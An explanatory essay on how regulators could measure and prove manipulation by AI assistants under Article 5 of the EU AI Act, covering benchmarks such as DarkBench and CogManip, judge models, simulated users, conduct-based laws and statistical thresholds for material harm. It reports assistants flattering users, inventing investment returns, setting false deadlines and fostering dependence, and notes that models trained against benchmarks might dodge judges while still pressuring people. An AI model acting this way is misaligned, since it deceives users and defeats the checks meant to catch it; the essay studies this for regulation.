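Keeping track of participants may matter more than recruiting very many of them. Suppose 1,000 children keep the feature, 1,000 lose it, and only 600 in each group answer the final questionnaire six months later. Among those who answer, 16% of the first group and 10% of the second are dependent, a difference of 6 percentage points. If nobody missing from the first group is dependent and everybody missing from the second is, the true effect is about −36 points. In the opposite case, it is about +44. If 950 in each group had answered with the same percentages, the true effect would be between about +1 and +11 points.

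No provider will wait several years before releasing a product, so a pre-launch test would have to rely on early signs such as distress during a short break from the assistant. The provider could then follow the same users for a year or more, with their consent, to see whether those signs predict lasting isolation, lost sleep or trouble at school. If they do not, passing the test would be little evidence that the product is safe.

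## Testing what the assistant says instead of how users respond

A provider can test an assistant much faster without human participants. A program sends the assistant hundreds of prepared messages, and a second model, called a *judge*, marks the replies that contain a manipulative technique. This costs little and exposes nobody to harm, and the provider can do it before release and after every update. A test for sycophancy might have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o before OpenAI released it.

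Tests of what the assistant says measure a model's *propensity*, meaning how often it uses manipulative techniques. Experiments with human participants measure *efficacy*, meaning how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to the model.

### How DarkBench and CogManip work

For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put together 660 messages intended to provoke six kinds of behaviour. They sent each message once to 14 models, and three of those models also judged all the replies. Human raters then labelled 1,680 examples. The last column below gives the range of agreement between the three judges and the human raters, measured by *Cohen's kappa*, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

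| Behaviour | Share of replies | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text while editing it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Producing harmful content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Favouring its developer's products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

The average was 48%, and individual models scored from 30% to 61%. The messages were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't show what share of everyday replies manipulate people. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

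Some categories fit Article 5 badly. In one friendship message, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks for encouragement, so a kind reply could easily count as a dark pattern. The harmful-content category includes requests for material such as an essay in favour of starvation diets. Writing one may be dangerous, but it doesn't manipulate the person who asked for it.

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tested 13 models, including some from 2026, in longer conversations. Their 1,000 scenarios cover emotional support, shopping, life planning, public issues and decisions near the limits of what rules allow. Each test has three steps:

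1. The tested model receives a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses. Before each reply, it writes down its strategy, which the user cannot see.
2. GPT-4o plays the user for four turns.
3. GPT-4o also acts as the judge. It reads the conversation and the strategy notes, then scores 15 techniques, such as fabrication and false urgency, from 0 to 10. It also estimates how well the simulated user kept an independent judgement.

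Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower than these four, although it is about as capable. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.4 points and its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.0.

The researchers supplied the hidden objective, as in the experiments with people, so a regulator investigating a particular assistant would have to repeat the test with the company's own instructions. Kran and colleagues could not do this for commercial chatbots because those instructions are private, but an authority may be able to demand them.

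### When the simulated user is unlike a real one

Yue and colleagues told the simulated user that it had a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted one of its weaknesses, so they partly decided in advance how effective manipulation would be. They averaged the results by model and scenario type, and report a correlation of −0.89 between the manipulation and user resistance scores. This is weak evidence about people, because the same judge assigned both scores and no people took part.

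Models are also poor at predicting what changes people's minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. Eight models took the role of the original poster and judged whether each reply was convincing. Their judgements agreed only slightly with those of the real posters, with kappas from 0.08 to 0.18. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and missed the modest advantage of confident wording. Both errors matter when testing for manipulation, because manipulation often relies on emotion and false confidence.

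Some of the models in that study accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, asked models whether they would rely on an AI's partial answer or look the answer up. Even the closest model's rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. These were fairly small open models, so stronger ones may do better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users in customer-service tasks were too cooperative and showed too little frustration. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users were least realistic as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

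The simulated user's behaviour matters even if the test only counts what the assistant writes, because the assistant's replies depend on what the user writes. The man who bought the crypto token kept raising doubts, and the assistant kept reassuring him. A cooperative simulated user might agree to buy after the second message, so the assistant would never need to mention the midnight deadline. A simulated user that never gives in could provoke pressure that few real customers would meet. According to *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), the choice of simulated user can even change which models appear most persuasive.

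A provider could avoid part of this problem by taking real conversations, with the users' consent, and having the new version of the assistant write only the next reply. The user's messages would then be real, but the test would miss pressure that builds over several turns.

### When the judge mistakes firm advice for pressure

Suppose one assistant tells someone with chest pain, "You need to go to hospital tonight," and another tells an investor, "You need to buy tonight." Both sentences are urgent and appeal to fear, but the first may save a life. A judge can tell them apart only with information about whether the danger or the deadline is real, and the transcript often doesn't contain it.

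CogManip's instructions to its judge make false alarms more likely. The judge is told that one extra sentence of empathy or a seemingly neutral suggestion can be manipulation, that it must score even weak signs if the tested model's strategy notes show a purpose, and that it should not give a zero lightly. The tested model has to write a strategy for achieving its hidden objective, so the judge will nearly always find a purpose. A low nonzero score may therefore be very weak evidence of manipulation.

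Yue and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human ratings of 1,680 conversations. After they adjusted for how generously each person scored, the correlation was 0.459. They consider this strong evidence that the judge is reliable. That seems overstated, because the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores.

People also disagree with one another, so a better judge would not solve the whole problem. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge and a human expert classified whether models had kept or revised a claim after a user objected. Their kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two human experts. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studied models influencing one another, found that its judge labelled the reframing of a finding as manipulation. When pairs of people checked the judge's persuasion labels, they gave the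 same answer 75% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.19. Kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, so the 0.19 exaggerates the disagreement, but this level of agreement is still a weak basis for a fine.

The results of even a carefully designed test can depend on which judge scores it. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who grew increasingly attached to an assistant over up to 12 turns, and compared them with matching control users who did not. Its scoring rules are meant to separate ordinary empathy from encouraging dependence. Two judges ranked the conversations similarly overall, with a correlation of 0.80. But they reached different conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons with the control users, and in seven of those they disagreed about whether the behaviour had increased or decreased.

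This is possible because the high correlation mostly reflects large differences between models. Two judges can agree that one assistant is much warmer than another but disagree about whether the warmer one becomes more encouraging as a user grows attached, which a regulator may well need to know.

False alarms are a particular problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, and a judge catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 585 conversations, of which 495 are not manipulative. People would have to check the flagged conversations and a sample of the rest to estimate how many manipulative ones the judge had missed.

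Before relying on a judge, researchers could give it pairs of conversations with identical wording but different facts. For example, the assistant might say in both that an offer closes at midnight, when this is true in only one. If the judge has the facts and still gives both the same score, it is reacting to tone.

### What these tests can prove under Article 5

A good test of the assistant's conduct addresses one condition of Article 5(1)(a), whether the system uses a manipulative or deceptive technique. If an assistant running on the company's own instructions invents returns in 300 of 1,000 test conversations, the company will struggle to call this an incidental error. Records of testing before release can also show whether the company took the precautions the European Commission expects.

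The test does not show that anyone would have decided differently, or that significant harm was likely. Akbulut and colleagues had already found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict how far people's views changed. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this link more directly. In the experiment, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a related belief before and after. In some groups, the model had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on AI.

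The researchers then scored every conversation with methods from four earlier studies of manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine measures had almost no correlation with the size of the change in belief. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Shen and colleagues conclude that existing judges are "linguistic classifiers" and not "behavioral predictors".

Models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But they were also given each person's initial rating, which helps because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can't go much higher. They predicted the direction of the change as well as its size, so the comparison with the older methods is not quite fair. A regulator could use a high manipulation score to decide which techniques to test on people, but should not treat it as a substitute for evidence of how people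 respond.

### Laws that regulate conduct directly

Lawmakers can avoid the problem of measuring influence by banning or requiring particular conduct. Three recent laws do this in different ways:

| | California: SB 243 | Texas: Responsible AI Governance Act | China: interim measures on human-like AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Companion chatbots must have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and must disclose that they are AI if users could reasonably think otherwise. Known minors get extra protection. | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intentional aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. | The December 2025 draft banned emotional manipulation and inducing unreasonable decisions through misleading information or "emotional traps". |
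| What must be proved | A missing safeguard or disclosure. People who sue must also show that the breach injured them. | The company's intention. Nobody has to have acted on the encouragement. | The banned conduct, although some of the bans refer to its effect on users. |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026. A new law will replace the rules on minors in 2027. | Took effect on 1 January 2026. | Final version issued in April 2026, with a start date of 15 July 2026. Its wording may differ from the draft. |

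California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants too, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). For users known to be minors, the law requires reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and a reminder every three hours to take a break.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the replacement, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July. As Eichen and Leong explain, operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must assess risks before release, undergo independent audits, and switch off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default. Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and children or their parents can sue over harm caused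 by a violation, according to GovBuddy (2026).

None of the three laws would clearly help the man who lost his savings. SB 243 would at most require a notice that he was talking to an AI. The Texas law would not apply because nobody encouraged him to hurt himself, hurt others or commit a crime. The Chinese draft addressed misleading information only in services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, which an ordinary investment assistant may not do.

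Because the Texas law requires intention, it may not cover a model that learns during training to validate suicidal thoughts because users rate agreeable replies highly. Its developer may never have aimed to encourage self-harm. Article 5 of the AI Act could still apply, since it covers effects as well as objectives. But if a chatbot were designed to cause harm, the Texas attorney general would not have to show that it had changed anyone's behaviour.

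### Whether to ban conduct without measuring its effect

Rules on conduct are much easier to enforce. An inspector can check for a break reminder by opening an account and waiting three hours, whereas an experiment on dependence could take months. Companies also know in advance what they have to do. Similarly, under the Digital Fairness Act's blacklist, regulators would not have to prove that each listed design influences consumers.

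The case for testing what the assistant says is strongest for harms that researchers cannot ethically cause in an experiment. In its analysis of a related bill, the California Senate (2026) acknowledged that the full effects of chatbots on children are unknown, but still supported safeguards. If lawmakers waited for proof of significant harm, some children would have to suffer it first.

But a rule can be easy to enforce and still achieve little. A teenager may dismiss the break reminder without reading it, and an inspector who only checks that it appears would miss this. Turning off memory may also do less than lawmakers hope, since in Kirk and colleagues' trial it made no difference to how engaging adults found the model. It might also force a child with a long-term illness to explain the illness again in every conversation.

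Broad rules can also take away useful services. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots. In his veto message, reproduced by the California Legislature, he supported protecting children but did not want to "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". According to a California Assembly analysis, trade associations called the obligations in SB 1119 overly prescriptive, and one group said the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. These groups have an interest in lighter rules, but small companies do find it harder to pay for audits.

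Specific rules also don't cover techniques that nobody thought to list. If a law banned companion chatbots from saying they would be lonely without the user, a company could switch to promising "one more thing", which kept people talking longer in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. If companies trained their models to pass a published benchmark, the models might learn to avoid the wording that judges recognise while still pressuring people in other ways.

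A general ban on "emotional manipulation", like the one in the Chinese draft, is harder to evade, but inspectors would again have to tell manipulation from sincere concern. Conduct rules therefore work best against conduct that has little legitimate use and that an inspector can check, such as setting a false deadline. The inspector can return after the deadline to see whether the offer is still open. A warm tone has many legitimate uses and offers no similar fact to check, so a regulator would need evidence of how it affects people before banning it.

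## How large an effect should count as material

An experiment can show how much more often people make a harmful choice when an assistant uses a particular technique. A regulator then has to decide whether the increase is large enough to count as material distortion. The European Commission asks for a "substantial" impact but gives no figure.

### Whether anyone has proposed a number

Nobody seems to have proposed a numerical threshold for Article 5. The European Commission's guidelines keep the consumer-law rule that authorities need not prove that a practice affected a certain percentage of consumers. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, calls the threshold high and says it includes "some highly subjective elements". Franklin and colleagues focused on defining the article's terms and extending it to the manipulation of preferences. Akbulut and colleagues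 discuss the article but judge their own results with significance tests.

The closest proposal, from Luguri and Strahilevitz, concerns dark patterns in American law. They argue for a "quantitative bright-line rule", which would use A/B tests to identify designs so manipulative that they should be unlawful. They point out that companies presumably use such tests to find the designs that earn them the most money.

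AI companies' own safety rules don't provide a number either. Thresholds for AI risk are still largely qualitative or based on what a model can do, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines a critical level of harmful manipulation as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, likely resulting in additional harm "at severe scale". The definition gives no figure for "substantially". It also sets a higher bar for harm than Article 5 does, so a model could fall short of the critical level and still break the law.

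### Six cut-offs applied to one trial

The following trial is invented and ignores the question of how researchers could run it ethically. Researchers randomly divide 4,000 savers into two groups of 2,000. The tested group talks to an assistant that makes up past returns for a crypto token, and the comparison group talks to the same assistant without the made-up returns. The harmful choice is to put most of one's savings into the token. In the tested group 180 people (9%) make that choice, compared with 80 (4%) in the comparison group.

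The effect, D, is 9 − 4 = 5 percentage points. Its *standard error*, which measures how much D would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial, is about 0.78 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 3.5 to 6.5 points. The *relative risk*, the ratio of the two shares, is 9/4 = 2.25, with an interval from about 1.7 to 2.9.

The table applies six possible cut-offs to these results. In the formulas, p₁ is the share in the tested group and p₀ is the share in the comparison group. The 3-point minimum and the €100 limit are arbitrary examples, and no authority has adopted any of the six cut-offs for Article 5.

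| Cut-off | Formula | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical significance | D / standard error > 1.96 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Standardised effect size, at least "medium" | 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀ ≥ 0.5 | 0.21 | No |
| Minimum percentage-point effect | p₁ − p₀ ≥ 3 points | 5 points | Yes |
| Net share, as in advertising surveys | p₁ − p₀ ≥ 15 points | 5 points | No |
| Relative risk above two | p₁ / p₀ > 2 | 2.25 | As a point estimate only |
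| Sliding scale | D × typical loss ≥ €100 per user | €900 if the loss is €18,000; €30 if it is €600 | Depends on the loss |

A company and a complainant could therefore agree on every number in the trial and still disagree about whether the distortion was material.

### Statistical significance and standardised effect sizes

If the invented returns made no difference, a gap as large as the one in this trial would arise by chance less than once in a billion trials. Requiring statistical significance makes sense as a minimum condition because it protects companies from being punished for a fluke.

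Statistical significance is a poor measure of an effect's size because it depends on how many people take part. With only 100 people per group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −2 to 12 points and the result would not be significant. With a million people per group, a rise from 4.0% to 4.1% would be significant. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find a significant effect for almost any change in wording.

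Google DeepMind treats statistical significance and importance as separate questions. Its study of Gemini 3 Pro, with 610 participants, found statistically significant differences from printed arguments on most measures of belief and behaviour. The company still concluded that the results did not come near its "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn before a model reaches the critical level. It did not publish a figure for those thresholds, so outsiders cannot check how far below them the results were.

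Researchers who measure many outcomes also need a stricter test, because some results will look significant by chance. Akbulut and colleagues ran eight overall tests in each of their three domains and adjusted the results for this. A regulator should check for such an adjustment before relying on a single striking result in a long report.

Standardised effect sizes measure how large an effect is relative to how much people vary, so a change in euros can be compared with a change on a loneliness scale. For averages, the usual measure is *Cohen's d*, which divides the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results spread). The formula in the table, *Cohen's h*, is a version for percentages. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If "substantial" meant at least medium, the invented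 assistant's effect would be well below the threshold for the ban.

These labels do not measure harm. Suppose the invented returns lead 3 savers in every 100 to invest an extra €18,000 and have no effect on anyone else. The average investment rises by €540. If the standard deviation is €5,000, Cohen's d is about 0.11, which is below the threshold for "small", even though 3% of users have risked their savings because of false information. Standardised measures are useful for comparing studies, but a regulator should not use them to decide a case.

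### Percentage points and survey shares

A minimum effect in percentage points is the easiest cut-off to explain to a judge, and an effect measured this way doesn't grow just because researchers recruit more people.

But there is no statistical reason to set the minimum at 3 points rather than 2 or 6. The result also depends heavily on who takes part. If half the savers in the trial had no money to invest, they could not make the harmful choice, and the effect would drop to about 2.5 points. The assistant would be no safer, but its effect would be below the 3-point cut-off. A regulator would therefore have to define the relevant users in advance, for example as people who ask the assistant where to put their savings.

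The 15% cut-off uses the same subtraction but comes from American rulings on false advertising. Its main attraction is that judges have worked with figures of this size for decades. It also prevents a few unusually credulous people from deciding a case. However, the figure counts people who were misled, not people who acted on the message. Suppose 25% of the tested group and 5% of the comparison group came to believe that the token had a strong record. The net share misled would be 20%, which would probably satisfy an American court, although only 5% changed their decision. Applying the 15% figure to decisions therefore sets a much stricter test than the American courts did.

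Both cut-offs leave unclear whether "substantial" describes how many people were affected or how badly each person's judgement was impaired. An effect of 5 points could mean that the false returns completely changed the minds of 100 people in 2,000 and had no effect on the rest, rather than slightly impairing every saver's judgement. The company would argue that the average user resisted, since 91% of the tested group did not make the harmful choice. That argument is serious when a regulator relies on the average person in a group, but weaker when it examines specific individuals, as the European Commission allows for personalised manipulation. When a regulator examines individuals, the percentage measures how often the assistant distorts behaviour. The regulator would need other evidence, such as what users believed when they bought, to show how badly the assistant impaired their judgement.

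### When an effect more than doubles the risk

A relative risk above two has a legal meaning that the other cut-offs lack. Of the 180 people in the tested group who made the harmful choice, about 80 would be expected to do so anyway, which leaves 100 extra cases. The *attributable fraction* is the extra cases divided by all the cases:

(relative risk − 1) / relative risk = 1.25 / 2.25 ≈ 56%

If the relative risk is two, 50% of the 180 people would have decided differently without the false returns. Above two, a person chosen at random from the 180 would more likely than not have decided differently. This matches the balance of probabilities, the standard that Denmark's regulator applies to Article 5.

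American courts developed the idea in lawsuits over drugs, chemicals and medical devices, where nobody could tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway. They have not applied it uniformly. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's list of rulings, includes a 2001 decision in New York in a case against Baxter Healthcare. The court excluded expert testimony on causation and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above two. In a 2005 case against Baxter, a federal appeals court discussed the requirement without deciding whether to adopt it.

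In the invented trial, the interval for the relative risk gives an attributable fraction between 43% and 66%. The best estimate is above half, but the data are also compatible with a fraction below half.

A more basic objection is that epidemiology deals with whether an agent can cause a disease in a population, not with what caused it in one person, as *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, explains. The attributable fraction is also only a lower bound on the probability of necessity, so a relative risk of 1.7 does not show that the technique probably made no difference to a given buyer.

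The rate is also much easier to double when few people would make the harmful choice without the technique. A rise from 0.1% to 0.25% passes the test, while a rise from 40% to 70% fails despite affecting 200 times as many people. If more than half of users would make the harmful choice anyway, no technique could double the rate. Experiments on real people show the same problem. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance task, explicit steering raised the share who switched funds by 30 percentage points, but the relative risk was only 1.85. Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild dark pattern added only 14.5 points but had a higher relative risk, about 2.3.

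A relative risk above two is useful in a dispute about one person's decision, as long as other evidence supports it, but it should not be the general test of whether an assistant materially distorts behaviour.

### A lower threshold for graver harm

A 5-point rise in people who buy an overpriced phone case is less worrying than a 5-point rise in people who stop taking insulin. A sliding scale therefore requires a smaller effect where the harm is worse. In the simplest version, a regulator multiplies the effect by the severity of the harm and compares the result with a fixed limit. If the limit is €100 per user, an effect of about 0.6 points counts as material when each affected person loses €18,000, but when the loss is €600 the effect must be nearly 17 points.

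A sliding scale for Article 5 would resemble risk management in other fields. Traditional risk management combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, whereas AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Developers also increasingly consider *marginal risk*, the extra risk compared with some baseline, but they use different baselines. A sliding scale would have the same problem, because D changes with the comparison condition.

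The main legal objection is that Article 5 has separate conditions for distortion and harm. Multiplying them lets a very grave harm make up for a trivial influence, or a huge influence make up for an insignificant loss. An assistant that tricked every user into losing €150 would exceed the €100 limit, but for most people that loss is not significant harm. The European Commission wants the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", which seems to rule out letting one condition make up for the other. There is also no agreed way to express suicide, dependence and lost savings in the same unit.

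A more modest version avoids most of these problems. The regulator would first require an effect clearly above zero and a harm that is significant for the people who suffer it. It would then set a lower minimum effect for irreversible harms than for recoverable ones. To illustrate, the minimum might be 1 point for serious physical injury and 5 points for financial loss. The Commission's guidance partly supports this principle, since it treats severity, reversibility and the vulnerability of those affected as relevant to harm, but it does not link them to the size of the distortion.

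### Above, below or unresolved

Whatever the threshold, a trial gives only an estimate of the effect. A yes-or-no rule based on the best estimate would treat 5.1 points as a breach and 4.9 as innocent, although another trial of the same assistant could easily reverse the order. With a confidence interval, a regulator can use three verdicts:

- The effect is above the threshold if the whole interval lies above it.
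- The effect is below the threshold if the whole interval lies below it.
- The question is unresolved if the interval contains the threshold.

For the invented trial, the verdict depends on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3.5 to 6.5 | Above |
| 5 points | 3.5 to 6.5 | Unresolved |
| 15 points | 3.5 to 6.5 | Below |
| Relative risk of 2 | 1.7 to 2.9 | Unresolved |

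The second verdict relies on *equivalence testing*, which statisticians developed to show that two treatments work about equally well. It is used to rule out an effect large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test is used to rule out an effect of zero. A full equivalence test must rule out large effects in both directions, usually with two one-sided tests. Under Article 5, only an increase in harmful choices would count against the company, so the test for a large increase is enough.

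The difference matters most when a company announces that it found "no significant effect". With 100 people per group, the announcement would be true, but the interval from −2 to 12 points would not rule out an effect of 3 or even 10 points. In the trial with a million people per group, the 0.1-point effect would be statistically significant but clearly below a 3-point threshold.

Google DeepMind's study found no statistically significant difference in manipulative efficacy between Gemini 3 Pro and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with 421 people talking to each model, a difference from a baseline rate of 20% would need to be about 8 percentage points or more for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The finding is compatible with equal efficacy, but also with a moderate increase.

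If Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards as a precaution. At first, it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but further analysis showed that the model had not. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may arise below the critical levels.

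A regulator should choose the outcome to measure and the threshold before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, once both sides know the effect is 5 points, the company will argue for a threshold of 15 and the complainant will argue for 3.

### What a precise answer costs

The smaller the effect that matters, the more people a trial needs. Researchers usually plan for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

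n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004, or about 6,500 people per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% takes about 25,600, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number. About 380 people per group would have been enough to detect the effect in the invented trial. Sabour and colleagues could use only 233 participants in total because their effects were around 30 points.

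Showing that an assistant is harmless also takes a large trial. If a technique has no effect on a choice that 20% of people make anyway, a company would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below 2 points. Showing that a relative risk is above two, when it is really 2.25 and the baseline is 4%, would take about 19,000 per group. The invented trial had 2,000 people in each group, which was more than enough to show that the false returns had an effect but far too few to settle whether they doubled the risk.

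A single-conversation trial with 13,000 people would cost €130,000, assuming €10 per participant. That is a large sum for a university department but small compared with the maximum fine, which is at least €35 million. A month-long trial of the same size, at €100 per participant, would cost €1.3 million. A company with millions of users could get the same precision from an ordinary A/B test, perhaps within a day.

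### Who should bear the uncertainty

Many cases will end up unresolved, so it matters which side loses them. The company would argue that the regulator should, citing the size of the fines and the Commission's advice to interpret the bans narrowly. In EU competition cases, where fines can also reach a share of worldwide turnover, the courts give the company the benefit of the doubt. If regulators punished companies on weak evidence, providers might also make their assistants less frank or stop them from giving financial and health advice, which many people find useful.

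The argument for caution is that the law aims to prevent harm and covers harm that is only reasonably likely. If a regulator had to wait for a precise estimate, many people could lose their savings in the meantime. The European Commission also takes its factors for judging significant harm by analogy from other preventive EU laws. It cites a 2004 ruling on cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, in which the Court of Justice allowed authorities to license an activity in a protected area only if no reasonable scientific doubt remained that it would be harmless. But the Commission borrows only these factors from such rulings, not their burden of proof, and chat assistants do not need a licence before release.

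American law separates prevention from liability more clearly. The judge Jack Weinstein, quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), wrote that an agency may restrict toxic substances "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", while a court awarding compensation needs a probability above 50%. Similarly, according to guidance for judges from the US National Academies, scientists may reasonably call a substance toxic despite uncertainty if the harm it might do far exceeds the benefit of using it. An authority enforcing Article 5 falls awkwardly between prevention and liability, because it both protects the public from future harm and punishes past conduct.

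An authority can decide whether to act by weighing the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let c be the harm from acting against a company when the effect is below the threshold, and m the harm from failing to act when it is above. Acting is the better choice if the probability that the effect is above the threshold exceeds c / (c + m). If a wrongful fine is nine times as bad as a missed one, the authority should be at least 90% sure before it fines anyone. If wrongly making a company remove a sentence is only a quarter as bad as wrongly leaving it in place, a probability of 20% is enough.

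In the hypothetical trial, someone who started with no strong view about the size of the effect would think there was about an 80% chance that the relative risk was above two. If doubling were the threshold, that probability would be too low for a fine under these illustrative costs, but easily high enough to justify removing the invented returns, because users lose nothing of value when false information is removed. If the technique were a warm tone, a mistaken order would take away something many people value, so c would be higher and the authority should ask for more evidence.

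This suggests that the evidence required should depend on the enforcement measure. A fine should require an effect clearly above the threshold, and proof of the technique and the harm. When the result is inconclusive, the authority should demand the company's test data and press for precautions that burden users little. The company can settle the question much more cheaply than anyone else, so it should have to explain why it hasn't done so.

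A company should not be presumed in breach just because it lacks a large trial. A start-up with 3,000 users cannot recruit 6,500 people per group, and even a large provider cannot test every sentence its assistant might write. The duty to test should therefore depend on the company's size and on how obvious the risk is. An assistant that invents investment returns when people ask about their savings would warrant a trial long before one that is slightly too positive about index funds.

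## Small effects on very many users

An effect of 0.1 percentage points would fall below any of the minimums suggested for a single trial, but among 10 million users it means 10,000 more people making a harmful choice. The European Commission's Guidelines could be used to argue for either disregarding or counting such an effect. The Commission writes in paragraph 91 that the individual effects "should be always material and significant in each case", but in paragraph 92 it treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether a harm is significant.

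The two paragraphs are compatible if the number of people affected matters only when the harm to each person is serious. It is then less obvious why the number matters, but one answer is that having more users makes serious harm more likely to happen at all. Suppose a companion chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of manipulating a user into seriously injuring themselves. This would probably never happen among 1,000 users, but it would happen about 100 times among 10 million. Each injury is significant in itself, and the number of users determines whether one is reasonably likely.

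### What "a group of persons" can mean

Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques that materially distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". There are at least four ways to read the second half of that phrase:

| A technique distorts a group's behaviour if it... | Support | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| appreciably impairs every member's ability to decide | Paragraph 91 requires material effects "in each case" | Hardly any technique works on everyone |
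| appreciably impairs the average member's ability | Paragraph 81 refers to the "average" individual in a targeted group | A technique that ruins 1% of users would escape |
| appreciably impairs some members' ability | The Commission's wellbeing chatbot is unlawful because of its effect on "certain users" | The word "group" adds little, since the article already protects "a person" |
| changes the group's total behaviour, however slightly it affects each member | The article refers to the behaviour of a group | A group has no single ability to make an informed decision, and paragraph 91 points the other way |

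The third reading fits chat assistants best. Paragraph 81 lets authorities look at specific individuals when manipulation is personalised. The overlap between "a person" and "a group" is not a serious objection, because laws often mention both the singular and the plural. The fourth reading has the least support, and it is the only one that would let a regulator add up trivial effects across users.

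The phrase "group of persons" appears again in the condition on harm, where a collective meaning is more plausible. The Commission's example is a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording of a real person, which may also harm others who share that person's ethnic origin or gender. The people harmed need not be the ones whose behaviour the system distorted. Even here, paragraph 91 makes it hard to add up small losses. An assistant that tricked 10 million people out of €2 each would take €20 million without significantly harming any of them.

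### Ten thousand extra cases

Suppose an assistant's flattery raises the share of users who put most of their savings into a speculative token from 1.0% to 1.1%. Among 10 million users, the number rises from 100,000 to 110,000.

To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, researchers would need about 163,000 people per group:

7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.011 × 0.989) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000

One of these groups alone would have more than twice as many people as Hackenburg and colleagues' political persuasion experiments, which had 76,977 participants in total. At €10 per participant, the trial would cost about €3.3 million. A trial with 2,000 people per group would be too small to show whether cases rose or fell. With the same percentages, its 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, or from 50,000 fewer cases to 70,000 more among 10 million users.

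The provider could run the larger trial on about 3% of its users. If it randomly switched off the flattery for half of its 10 million users, the interval would narrow to between 0.087 and 0.113 percentage points. It could then estimate that flattering everyone causes between 8,700 and 11,300 extra cases.

This narrow interval accounts only for chance. With an effect of 0.1 points, small flaws in the trial matter as much as the flattery does. For example, if flattered users stay in the app longer, the provider may record more of the purchases they would have made elsewhere. The provider would have to check that it measures both groups in the same way, and a regulator should ask to see those checks.

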